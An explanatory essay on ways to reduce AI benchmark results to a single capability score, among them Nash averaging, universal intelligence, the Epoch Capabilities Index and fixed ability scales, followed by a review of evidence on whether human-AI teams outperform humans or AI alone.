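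Balduzzi and colleagues also proposed Nash averaging, a rule that sets the weights from the results. It treats evaluation as a contest in which one player picks a mix of AI systems to score as high as possible, while an opponent picks a mix of tasks to keep the score down. The opponent's best mix supplies the weights, and if several mixes are equally good, the method takes the most even one. Adding copies of a task makes no difference, because the copies don't help the opponent. For systems A and B, the method gives the third test a weight of 0.4, at which the two tie.

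Nash averaging can change how AI systems compare with people. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 players, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari video games. AI systems had seemed to be better than people at these games, but under Nash averaging the human tied with the best of them. They concluded that the collection contained too many games that suited the AI systems of the time. The tie is weaker evidence of equal ability than it seems, because the method gives the same score to every player in the best mix. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) also argues that Nash averaging may score systems on only a few tasks even when data on many are available, and that it leaves no way to give important tasks more weight.

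### A score over every possible environment

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argued that there is no privileged way to weight all possible goals and environments. The best-known attempt to find one is Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. On this view, Garry Kasparov was more intelligent than Deep Blue even after losing to it, because he would still have been a strong player if the rules of chess had changed, while Deep Blue would have been useless until people reprogrammed it.

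To turn the definition into a number, they describe every task as an environment that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards. An agent's universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe therefore has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about one millionth.

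Legg and Hutter need unequal weights because equal weights on infinitely many environments would not add up to a finite total. They favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same principle. For example, the accepted next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same numbers and gives 58.

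However, the length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. In theory, that language is the code of a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes every K by at most a fixed number of bits. This is harmless for many purposes in mathematics, but a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

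*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how much an agent's score can depend on the choice of reference machine, which sets the weight of each environment. For any agent that a computer could run, even one that does nothing, there is a reference machine on which its score is as close as we like to the highest possible. The choice can also ruin the score of AIXI, a theoretical agent that has the highest possible score on its own reference machine. We can construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. On a machine that gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0 while many simple agents score close to 1.

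Ranking agents by dominance instead of weighted scores doesn't help either. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent dominates any other across all computable environments. If two agents ever act differently in a way that affects their rewards, some environment rewards the first agent's choice forever and punishes the second's. This is the extreme case of splitting abilities so finely that every agent is best at something.

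A defender of universal intelligence can reply that these reference machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. But it is hard to define a natural machine. One proposal requires the machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard. Another researcher tried to derive a natural choice from how easily machines simulate each other, and found that the method has no solution. The formula is still a precise statement of what general intelligence might mean, but using it to rank an AI and a person requires choosing a reference machine, and that choice determines the weights.

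### Letting the purpose choose the rule

All these results concern rules that are supposed to work without knowing what the scores are for. Once we know the purpose, it often settles the rule. If we treat each score as a percentage chance of success, or as an amount of work done per hour, A and B compare as follows:

| Purpose | Rule | A | B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A job in which three steps must all succeed | Product | 16% | 24% | B |
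| A production line with three stages | Minimum | 20 | 62 | B |
| Three equally valuable kinds of work | Sum | 200 | 186 | A |
| A danger that needs only one of the abilities | Maximum | 90 | 62 | A |

When the steps succeed or fail independently, the product gives the chance of completing them all, which here is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.16. The minimum applies to a production line because the slowest stage holds up the rest. A sum is right for interchangeable work, where an extra hour's output of one kind is worth as much as an hour's output of another. For a danger that needs only one ability, the strongest ability matters most, so A is more worrying even though it is worse at the three-step job.

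The same person may need different rules for attack and defence. An attacker breaking into a computer network needs only one method that works, so the maximum is a reasonable guide to how dangerous an AI attacker is. A defender has to block every method, and the attacker will look for the weakest point, so the minimum suits defence better. A would therefore make a good attacker but a poor defender. Nash averaging assumes that an opponent chooses the tasks, so it makes more sense for defence than for a general league table.

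We also have to check whether a weak step is unavoidable. If a person or another program can do the third step perfectly, A completes the job 81% of the time and B only 38%. GPT-5's score of zero for storing long-term memories wouldn't matter for translating a single letter, but it would be disqualifying for an assistant who has to learn a client's preferences over a year, unless something else stored the information. Reynolds notes that many models already rely on long context windows, which let them take in a lot of text at once, or on looking things up in outside records.

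The disagreement between Hendrycks and Fourati is therefore partly about which kind of work an AGI score should represent. Fourati argues that abilities depend on each other, which is right for work that consists of a chain of necessary steps. An average would better predict how much of a large set of separate tasks a system could do. But Hendrycks and colleagues say their score does not directly predict automation, and unless it has some other purpose, it is hard to see what would make either scoring rule correct.

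Real work often mixes these patterns. A tax office handles thousands of separate returns, and for each one someone has to read the forms and then apply the law. The right score is a weighted sum over types of return. Each term is the chance of reading the forms correctly times the chance of then applying the law correctly, and each weight is the number of returns of that type, which the office can count. Anyone setting a capability limit to prevent harm has to find out whether one ability is enough to cause the harm or several are needed together.

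When millions of people use a model for different things, no single purpose can determine how to combine its scores. One option is to publish all the scores and let each user combine them. The other is a general index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses many benchmarks to place AI models on one scale. Such an index is useful for many purposes at once only if models that are better at one ability tend to be better at the others, so that most sensible ways of combining the scores rank the models in nearly the same order.

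## How far one number describes real AI systems

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others too. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank AI models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median is only modestly higher for two benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, than for two in different categories (0.79 versus 0.68). For comparison, people's scores on two individual cognitive tests usually correlate at 0.3 to 0.4.

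When correlations are this high, one model often dominates another. By the formula used earlier for people, one model dominates the other in about 35% of pairs when ten skills all correlate at 0.7, compared with 12% when they correlate at 0.4.

But much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI points out that some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any test will rank models that far apart in the same order. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability among pupils aged 5 to 15, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it predicts almost nothing about reading among ten-year-olds.

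Suppose general progress adds a variance of V to models' scores on each of two benchmarks, and factors specific to each benchmark add a variance of 1. The correlation between the two sets of scores is then V/(V + 1), which is 0.75 if the models span many years and V is 3, but 0.33 if they all come from the same few months and V is 0.5. The median correlation of 0.73 is therefore good evidence that a 2025 model beats a 2022 model at most things, but much weaker evidence about how two models released in the same month compare.

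### How the Epoch index works

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe how the ECI arrives at a single number for each model. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows the formula

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty and α_b is its slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that keeps every score between 0% and 100%. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

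On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, so the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.1 and a slope of 4, it would predict 12% and 90%. The same difference in ability can therefore produce a gap of 10 percentage points on one test and 78 on another.

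Ho and colleagues had only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or about 19%. They could still put everything on one scale because different benchmarks had some models in common. Suppose an old model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and a new model has taken the medium test and a hard one. The medium test shows how far apart the two models are, and that gap helps to show how much harder the hard test is than the easy one. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. To make these links reliable, Ho and colleagues left out any model with scores on fewer than four benchmarks.

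The links are accurate only to the extent that all the tests measure the same thing. If the medium test is about coding and the new model specializes in coding, the method will overestimate the model's general ability, and therefore the difficulty of the hard test.

The scale also needs a fixed point. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Ho and colleagues set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0. Epoch AI instead scales the published index (ECI) so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150. A single ECI value therefore means nothing by itself, and it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

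One number predicts scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula accounts for 71% of the variance on average, and on those with more than 40 scores it accounts for 81%. These percentages overstate how well the formula predicts, because Ho and colleagues fitted it to the same scores. In a better test, using data from outside the fit, the abilities account for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of METR's time horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. However, abilities and time horizons both rise with each generation of models, so comparing old models with new ones inflates this figure too.

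Because σ always rises with ability, the model with the higher C must have the higher predicted score on every benchmark. The formula therefore makes every pair of models a case of dominance and cannot represent incomparable pairs, in which each model scores higher on some benchmarks.

Real models don't always score as the formula predicts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which requires understanding images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. In a section on this limit, Ho and colleagues write that ability probably depends on a range of skills, so one model may be ahead at coding and behind at understanding images. They suggest building versions of the index with several dimensions.

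They also note that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that the index leaves out speed and price. As with a plain average, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside the general ECI. A model with a mathematics index of 160 does as well on mathematics as would be expected of a model with a general ECI of 160. On these indexes, GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low general ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

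### General capability and "Claudiness"

In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch AI, looked for what the single number leaves out. He used principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture as much of the variation among models as possible.

The largest component captured about half of the variance. Its main weights are all positive and similar in size, from 0.19 to 0.30, so a model gets a high value by doing well at nearly everything. It therefore measures general capability, much like the ECI.

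The next component was much smaller. Burnham compared it with components from randomly generated data and found that it was only borderline significant and that the rest looked like noise. According to Ho and colleagues, general capability and this smaller component together explain most of the variance.

A model gets a high value on the smaller component if it is good at operating computers and carrying out long tasks but weak at video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. The five models with the highest values were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all OpenAI models.

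The data had many gaps, which Burnham filled with estimates based on the five most similar models. This probably makes the models look a little more orderly than they are. But the pattern is unlikely to be pure chance, because it fits Anthropic's known focus on coding agents.

General capability explains about as much of the variance among AI models as the general component does among people, which was around 40% in Carroll's reanalysis. The cause could still be quite different. Burnham describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies all the tasks, so a developer who improves it gets a model that is better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but the scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on them all at once.

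Existing benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds, but results on a task that no developer had worked on would differ. In the deep world, a model with a high index would do well on it, whereas in the contingent world the index would be little help in predicting the result. Burnham takes the Claude component as weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's work on coding did not also produce exceptional results in advanced mathematics. He gives more weight to developers' heavy investment in specialised training data for particular industries, which would make little sense if all skills improved together. The obvious experiment is to test models on an unusual task, but outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual.

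### Abilities on fixed scales

An index like the ECI describes a model by comparing it with other models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) instead describe a model by how demanding a task can become before the model fails. They wrote 18 scales, each explaining what a task demands at every level from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover skills such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes.

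GPT-4o then rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Its ratings on a sample of questions had an average correlation of 0.86 with the consensus of five people. Romero and colleagues later tried to connect these scales to the world population.

A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions that demand no more than that level on any other scale. Llama 3.1 405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. It answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly, but that percentage depends on the mix of questions. If the test contained 500 copies of every level 5 question, the model's score would fall below 40%, while its ability would still be 4.3.

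Profiles of 15 models showed that different kinds of development improve different abilities. Knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models trained to reason step by step gained most in logic, mathematics and picking out relevant information. They also gained in understanding other minds, though only about 300 questions tested this. A single index would add these gains together.

To find out whether the profiles are useful, Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program for each model to predict, from a question's ratings, whether the model would answer it correctly. They scored the predictions by the chance that the program gives a question the model got right a higher probability of success than one it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and so does a model's average score, because it gives every question the same probability. The table shows the program's results next to those of a language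 model trained on the text of the questions:

| Questions to predict | Ratings on the scales | Text of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings help most when the questions are least familiar, which is when a prediction is most useful. The predictions were worse for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, at 0.71 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues suspect this is because they had too few questions hard enough to make it fail. None of these results can be compared directly with the ECI's, because the ECI predicts average scores on whole benchmarks, which is easier than predicting single answers.

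*Nature* published the study in April 2026. *ADeLe*, a summary by Microsoft, one of the organisations involved, reports an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the 2025 version, the results for these two models, by the measure in the table, are 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks and slightly lower on new ones. If Microsoft's figure is the same statistic, it isn't the share of predictions that were correct.

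### Matching profiles to jobs

In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) applied a similar method to employment. Two AI models rated how much 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks demand each of 18 capabilities. The team dropped two capabilities on which the raters disagreed and merged the other 16 into eight dimensions, because questions that demanded one capability often demanded others. Six models from Google and OpenAI then answered the questions.

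The team also surveyed 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehouse work to programming. Each employee chose the five most important activities in their job. For each activity, they divided 100 points among the five capabilities a "robot helper" would need most.

All six models had a similar profile. They were strongest at factual memory, social cognition and language. They were weakest at object permanence (keeping track of things that are out of sight), followed by instrumental reasoning and action planning. The employees gave planning a high weight for nearly every activity, so most jobs need an ability that the models were generally weak at. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception in planning, with an estimate of 4.25, while the next-best model had 2.37.

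The low result for object permanence is easy to see in the raw scores. The models correctly answered 46% of the questions that require it, compared with 65% of those that require social cognition. The low result for instrumental reasoning is less clear. The models correctly answered 57% of the questions that require it and 59% of those that require factual memory, and more than nine-tenths of all questions require both. Yet the estimates are far apart, at 1.2 for instrumental reasoning and 5.6 for factual memory. Most of that gap depends on how the statistical model attributes wrong answers to questions that demand several abilities. The estimates for the three weakest dimensions are also the hardest to separate from the others.

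Prunty and colleagues don't assume that level 4 on one scale is as hard as level 4 on another, so the claim that a model is "worse at planning than at remembering facts" depends on how they happened to write the levels.

To check the method, the team simulated answers from 20 artificial test-takers with known ability profiles, then estimated the profiles from those answers. The estimates had an average correlation of 0.84 with the true abilities. The team also ranked pairs of test-takers by their suitability for an activity and got about 90% of the pairs right. But the simulation used the same assumptions as the analysis, so it couldn't test those assumptions. Nobody has yet checked the suitability scores against real work, and the team recommends them only for choosing which tasks to try out first.

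Profiles also go out of date quickly. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) used the ECI to measure how outdated the models in academic papers are. The median paper tested models 10.45 points below the best one available at the time of testing, which is about half the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. Most of the testing dates are estimates, but among papers that give the date, the median gap is 3.52 points. The workplace study appeared in August 2026, but its six models include GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini and no Claude model, so its list of weaknesses may not apply to the leading models.

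### Ratings by experts

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked experts to rate AI in nine domains. Its AI Capability Indicators run from level 1, which covers problems that AI solved long ago, to level 5, at which AI can do everything that people can do in that domain. The latest ratings are:

| Level | Domains |
|---|---|
| 3 | Language; creativity; knowledge, learning and memory; vision |
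| 2 | Social interaction; problem solving; metacognition and critical thinking; manipulation of objects; robotic intelligence |

The ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024, so the rating of 2 for problem solving predates the models that prove research-level theorems. The OECD presents the indicators as a beta version and says the next edition will rate reasoning models such as o3.

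All nine ratings are 2 or 3 partly because of how the experts built the scales. They put abilities that AI already had at the lower levels and those it still lacked at levels 4 and 5. A 3 in both language and vision therefore doesn't mean that AI is equally close to human ability in both.

The ratings also describe the best AI system in each domain. Creativity got a 3 because of AlphaZero, a program that plays board games, while typical language models would get a 2. The manipulation rating is based on robot arms. No single system has all the ratings in the table, so the table can't show whether any one AI system dominates a person.

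### Why the line doesn't extend to people

The six models in the workplace study differed less from each other than each model's abilities varied across dimensions. One number can describe a group like this quite well, because the models differ mainly in overall level. But that number leaves out the pattern of strengths and weaknesses they share, which matters most when we compare them with people.

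The ADeLe Team, which developed the general scales, explains that statistical methods can miss an ability because they rely on differences between the members of a group. If every model of a generation has the ability, or every model lacks it, there are no differences to analyze. The results also depend on which models are in the group. One analysis of language models in 2023 found three factors and another found only one, while Burnham found two components in 2025. The team thinks it is inconsistent to say both that language models have only one to three abilities and that they are jagged. However, the two claims are compatible if the factors count the ways models differ from each other rather than the abilities they have.

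A small example shows what goes wrong when people join the group. Suppose three AI models and three people get these scores:

| | Mathematics | Reading pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Person 1 | 2 | 7 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Person 3 | 6 | 9 |

The correlation between the two skills is 1 among the models and 1 among the people, so a single number can rank the members of each group without losing anything. But in the combined group the correlation is −0.58. Based on the pattern among the models, Person 3's mathematics score of 6 would predict a picture-reading score of 1, but the real score is 9. Model 3 and Person 3 are incomparable, even though each is the best of a group that has a perfect ranking.

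In the digit span test, a standard part of intelligence tests, an examiner reads out a string of digits and the person repeats it. Suppose digit span has a correlation of 0.4 with reasoning. Someone three standard deviations above average at digit span would then be expected to be 1.2 standard deviations above average at reasoning, which is better than about 88% of people. A voice recorder can repeat a thousand digits without a mistake, but it can't reason at all. The test measures the ability to repeat digits in both cases, but that ability is a sign of other abilities only in people.

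Language models are a less extreme example. People who know a lot tend to reason well, perhaps because the same abilities help them to learn, but a language model can get its knowledge from reading far more text than any person could. In Hendrycks and colleagues' table, GPT-4 got most of the points for general knowledge but none for on-the-spot reasoning, a combination that would be very hard to find in a person.

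We could put people on the ECI scale if the same difficulties and slopes predicted their scores, but people and models don't find roughly the same benchmarks hard. On the visual puzzles mentioned at the start, adults scored almost twice as high as the best model. But most adults would score close to zero on research-level mathematics, where the best models of the time already solved some problems. A single ability value C for adults can't fit both results, because it would have to be higher than the best models' C for the puzzles and lower for the mathematics.

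Fixed scales avoid part of this problem, because a model's profile doesn't depend on which other models took the test. Prunty and colleagues suggest giving people selections of the same rated questions, which would produce human and AI profiles in the same units. A researcher could then see on which dimensions people or AI models are ahead, and by how much. Turning the two profiles into one ranking would still require a weight for each dimension, and researchers can't get those weights from the correlations among AI models.

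## AI-human teams as a third party to the comparison

In the earlier example, Ruth is better at reading pictures and the AI model is better at mathematics and writing, which is a reason to have them work together. If each task went to whichever is better at it, the pair would score 9 in mathematics, 8 in writing and 9 in reading pictures, and would dominate both members. Cui and Yasseri (2024) argue more generally in *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* that people and AI have complementary abilities and can together surpass what either achieves alone.

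The pair reaches 9, 8 and 9 only if someone sorts the tasks correctly and the sorting takes no time or effort. We can judge how well real teams do by comparing the team's score (T) with the scores of the human alone (H) and the AI alone (A). A team shows augmentation if T is higher than H, and synergy if T is higher than both H and A.

Teams often do better than people alone (augmentation) without doing better than both people alone and the AI alone (synergy). *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI's advice 69%. If the law requires a human to make a decision, the alternative to the team is an unaided human, so augmentation is the right measure. If an employer is free to let the AI work alone, a team like this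 one costs more and does worse than the AI.

### Averages across experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues found 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that had measured the performance of humans alone, AI alone and the two together. These experiments provided 370 effect sizes. To combine different kinds of scores, the researchers expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

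Augmentation averaged 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores are normally distributed, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people without it. Synergy averaged −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07), so teams did worse on average than their better member.

Synergy averaged −0.27 in decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, and +0.19 in creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image. The figure for creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and is compatible with no synergy. Explaining the AI's answer to people, or telling them how confident the AI was, made no significant difference.

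Which member was stronger mattered even more. Synergy averaged 0.46 when the human alone outperformed the AI, and −0.54 when the AI outperformed the human. Yet AI improved people's results more when it was the stronger member, by 0.74 compared with 0.46 when the human was stronger. The 0.46 is the same as the synergy figure because synergy and augmentation are the same comparison when the human is stronger. The 0.74 improvement closed only a little over half of the gap between the people and the AI.

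Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), that covers only generative AI. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and they repeat the process as new studies appear. The October run covers 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. Augmentation averages 0.53 and synergy −0.35. The synergy figure is based on much less evidence, because only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, while 451 provided an augmentation figure. Without the outlying experiments, synergy averages −0.20.

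The change from −0.23 to −0.35 doesn't show that teams have become worse. The confidence intervals overlap, and the two reviews have almost no studies in common. Both include only peer-reviewed experiments, so their evidence lags behind the best current models. The augmentation figures may be too high, because smaller experiments in both reviews tended to report larger gains.

In the newer review, teams in which the human and the AI handled different parts of a task showed more augmentation and more synergy than other teams. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a finding to investigate further because they tested many features without correcting for the number of comparisons. The 2024 review had little evidence on dividing tasks this way because only three of its experiments assigned the parts in advance.

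### Picking between two answers

The design that gave the hotel results also produced one of the clearest cases of synergy. When classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%.

To estimate how good the team's judgement must have been, suppose that the human's errors and the AI's errors are independent, and that the team must pick one of their two answers. Both are right on 0.81 × 0.73, or 59.1%, of the images. Both are wrong on 5.1%, and exactly one is right on 35.7%. The team's choice affects its score only in that last group, so a team that always picked correctly would score 94.9%.

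If h is the human's accuracy, a is the AI's, and q is the share of correct picks when exactly one of them is right, the team's accuracy is

T = ha + q × [h(1 − a) + a(1 − h)].

Tossing a coin gives a q of 50%, and the team then scores the average of its two members. Always keeping the human's answer on the birds gives a q of 61%, and the team then scores exactly what the human would have scored alone. To beat the human, the team has to pick correctly more often than that. The table applies the formula to the birds, the hotel reviews and an invented case with a much stronger AI:

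| | Birds | Hotel reviews | Strong AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 81% | 55% | 60% |
| AI alone | 73% | 73% | 95% |
| Team with perfect picking | 94.9% | 87.9% | 98% |
| Correct picks needed to match the better member | 61% | 69% | 93% |
| Actual team | 90% | 69% | – |
| Correct picks this implies | 86% | 60% | – |

A strong AI is hard to improve on. In the last column, even perfect picking adds only 3 points to the AI's 95%. A person who picked correctly nine times out of ten would lower the score to 93.9%.

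The formula gives the same result if the human and the AI swap accuracies, so it can't explain why real teams did better when the human was the stronger member. The reason must lie in how people choose between their own answer and the AI's. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Part of the reason may simply be that the human made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they reviewed. Someone who tends to stick with their own answer loses little accuracy if they are the stronger member, but a lot if they are the weaker one.

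Human and AI errors are seldom fully independent. If both tend to misidentify birds in blurred photographs, there are fewer images on which exactly one is right. In the extreme case, where the AI fails on every bird that the human gets wrong, no method of choosing between their answers could raise the team's accuracy above the human's 81%. The team's observed accuracy of 90% rules this out, unless seeing the AI's answer led people to correct answers that neither would have given alone.

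People could also learn to pick better if they found out which answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyzes the 74 papers in the 2024 review. Most of the studies lacked features that help people learn, such as feedback on outcomes. Those that gave feedback had somewhat higher synergy, but the evidence is tentative because no experiment varied the feedback directly.

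### Why people don't simply defer

An AI-human team is almost by definition at least as capable as the AI alone, since the best the team can do includes passing on the AI's output unchanged. The team is guaranteed to perform at least as well as the AI only if deferring has no downside, the human knows when to defer, and the AI's answer is as good as it would have been without the human.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes a randomised trial in which doctors didn't know when to defer to GPT-4. Doctors who could consult the model scored 76% on written cases, doctors without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors with access would have scored 16 points higher if they had copied the model's answers.

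A later trial reduced the loss by changing how doctors and AI worked together. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 doctors a customised GPT-4 that made its own diagnosis, compared it with the doctor's and commented on the differences. Doctors who consulted the AI from the start scored 85%, and those who first answered on their own scored 82%. With ordinary reference sources, doctors scored 75%. The AI alone scored 90% according to the paper's abstract and 87% according to its results section. Neither group of doctors differed significantly from the AI, but the comparison used only 30 of the AI's answers, so it could easily have missed a real gap of a few points. The trial is good evidence that working with the AI improved doctors' scores (augmentation), but it gives no sign that the teams did better than the AI alone, as synergy would require.

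Everett and colleagues also noticed that people can make the AI's answer worse. They had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. Judging from the transcripts, doctors who answered first still seemed to influence the AI, so a doctor who then deferred to it was partly deferring to their own first guess.

Members of the public who used language models fell much further short of what the models achieved alone. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked which conditions might be relevant. Given the full descriptions, three language models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group, most of whom used internet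 search or their own knowledge.

Much of the loss happened before the model gave a good answer. In 16 of 30 conversations examined closely, the user's first message left out important information, and the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of all conversations. Users then failed to recognise the good suggestions. About 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were correct, and users' final lists were only slightly more accurate, at 39%. Users who copied down every condition the model mentioned would have been about twice as likely to include a relevant one as users actually were, but their success rate would still have been far below 94.9%.

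The models in that study, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now old, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The 94.9% is also a somewhat artificial standard, because the models were given full descriptions written by doctors. At home, the patient has to provide the facts, so the AI can't do the job alone.

A team can even do worse than both of its members. Kahn (2025), in *The problem with 'human in the loop' AI?*, reports an experiment with advertisements for beauty products. Advertisements made entirely by AI did best, raising the share of people who clicked by 19%. Advertisements that human experts made and AI then edited did worse than the experts' unedited work. Kahn points out that the researchers didn't test having experts edit advertisements made by AI. People were almost a third less likely to buy the product if they learned that AI had made the advertisement.

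A well-designed division of work between AI and humans can improve breast cancer screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, in which two people read each scan. AI support also cut the reading workload by 44%. The trial had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it is evidence of augmentation but can't be used to test for synergy.

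Augmentation can also grow because people lose skill. In another study that Sánchez covers, doctors who had become used to AI during colonoscopies went back to working without it. The share of examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, had fallen from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was a before-and-after comparison, so the drop may have other causes. But if people do lose skill, H falls, and the gap between T and H widens even though the team is no better than before.

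### Chess teams

Human-computer teams have a longer history in chess than almost anywhere else. In 1998 Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in Spain in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov's advantage in calculation counted for much less when both players had computers to calculate for them.

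In 2005 an online "freestyle" chess tournament allowed any combination of people and computers. Teams with human members beat the strongest machines that entered alone. Two American amateurs with three computers won, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov later argued that the amateurs won because they had a better process for working with the machines, and that this mattered more than skill at chess.

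Engines have become so much stronger since that tournament that a person who overrules one will rarely be right, though people still cite the tournament as evidence that humans and computers are better together. The most useful evidence comes from correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use engines. Almost all top-level correspondence games now end in draws, so whatever the humans add seldom decides a game. Freestyle tournaments have become rare, and there is little direct evidence of how a team would do against a current engine alone.

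Synergy in chess therefore seems to have lasted only from when people stopped doing better alone until they had little left to add. Other work may not follow the same path, because a chess engine has complete information about the board, while a medical chatbot depends on what the patient tells it.

### Software developers with AI

Experienced programmers can greatly misjudge how much AI helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large software projects that they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed that AI had cut their time by 20%. Tasks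 actually took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI.

Even in those cases, the developers were free to ignore the AI and match their unaided speed, just as the doctors could have matched GPT-4 by copying its answers. But the developers would have had to know which tasks the AI would slow down, and their estimates show that they didn't.

The first trial used AI tools from early 2025, mainly a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. In February, METR (2026) published results from a follow-up with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. For ten developers from the first trial, AI now cut task time by an estimated 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For the 47 new recruits, the estimated cut was 4%, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase.

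METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. The trial therefore missed many tasks on which AI was likely to save the most time. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

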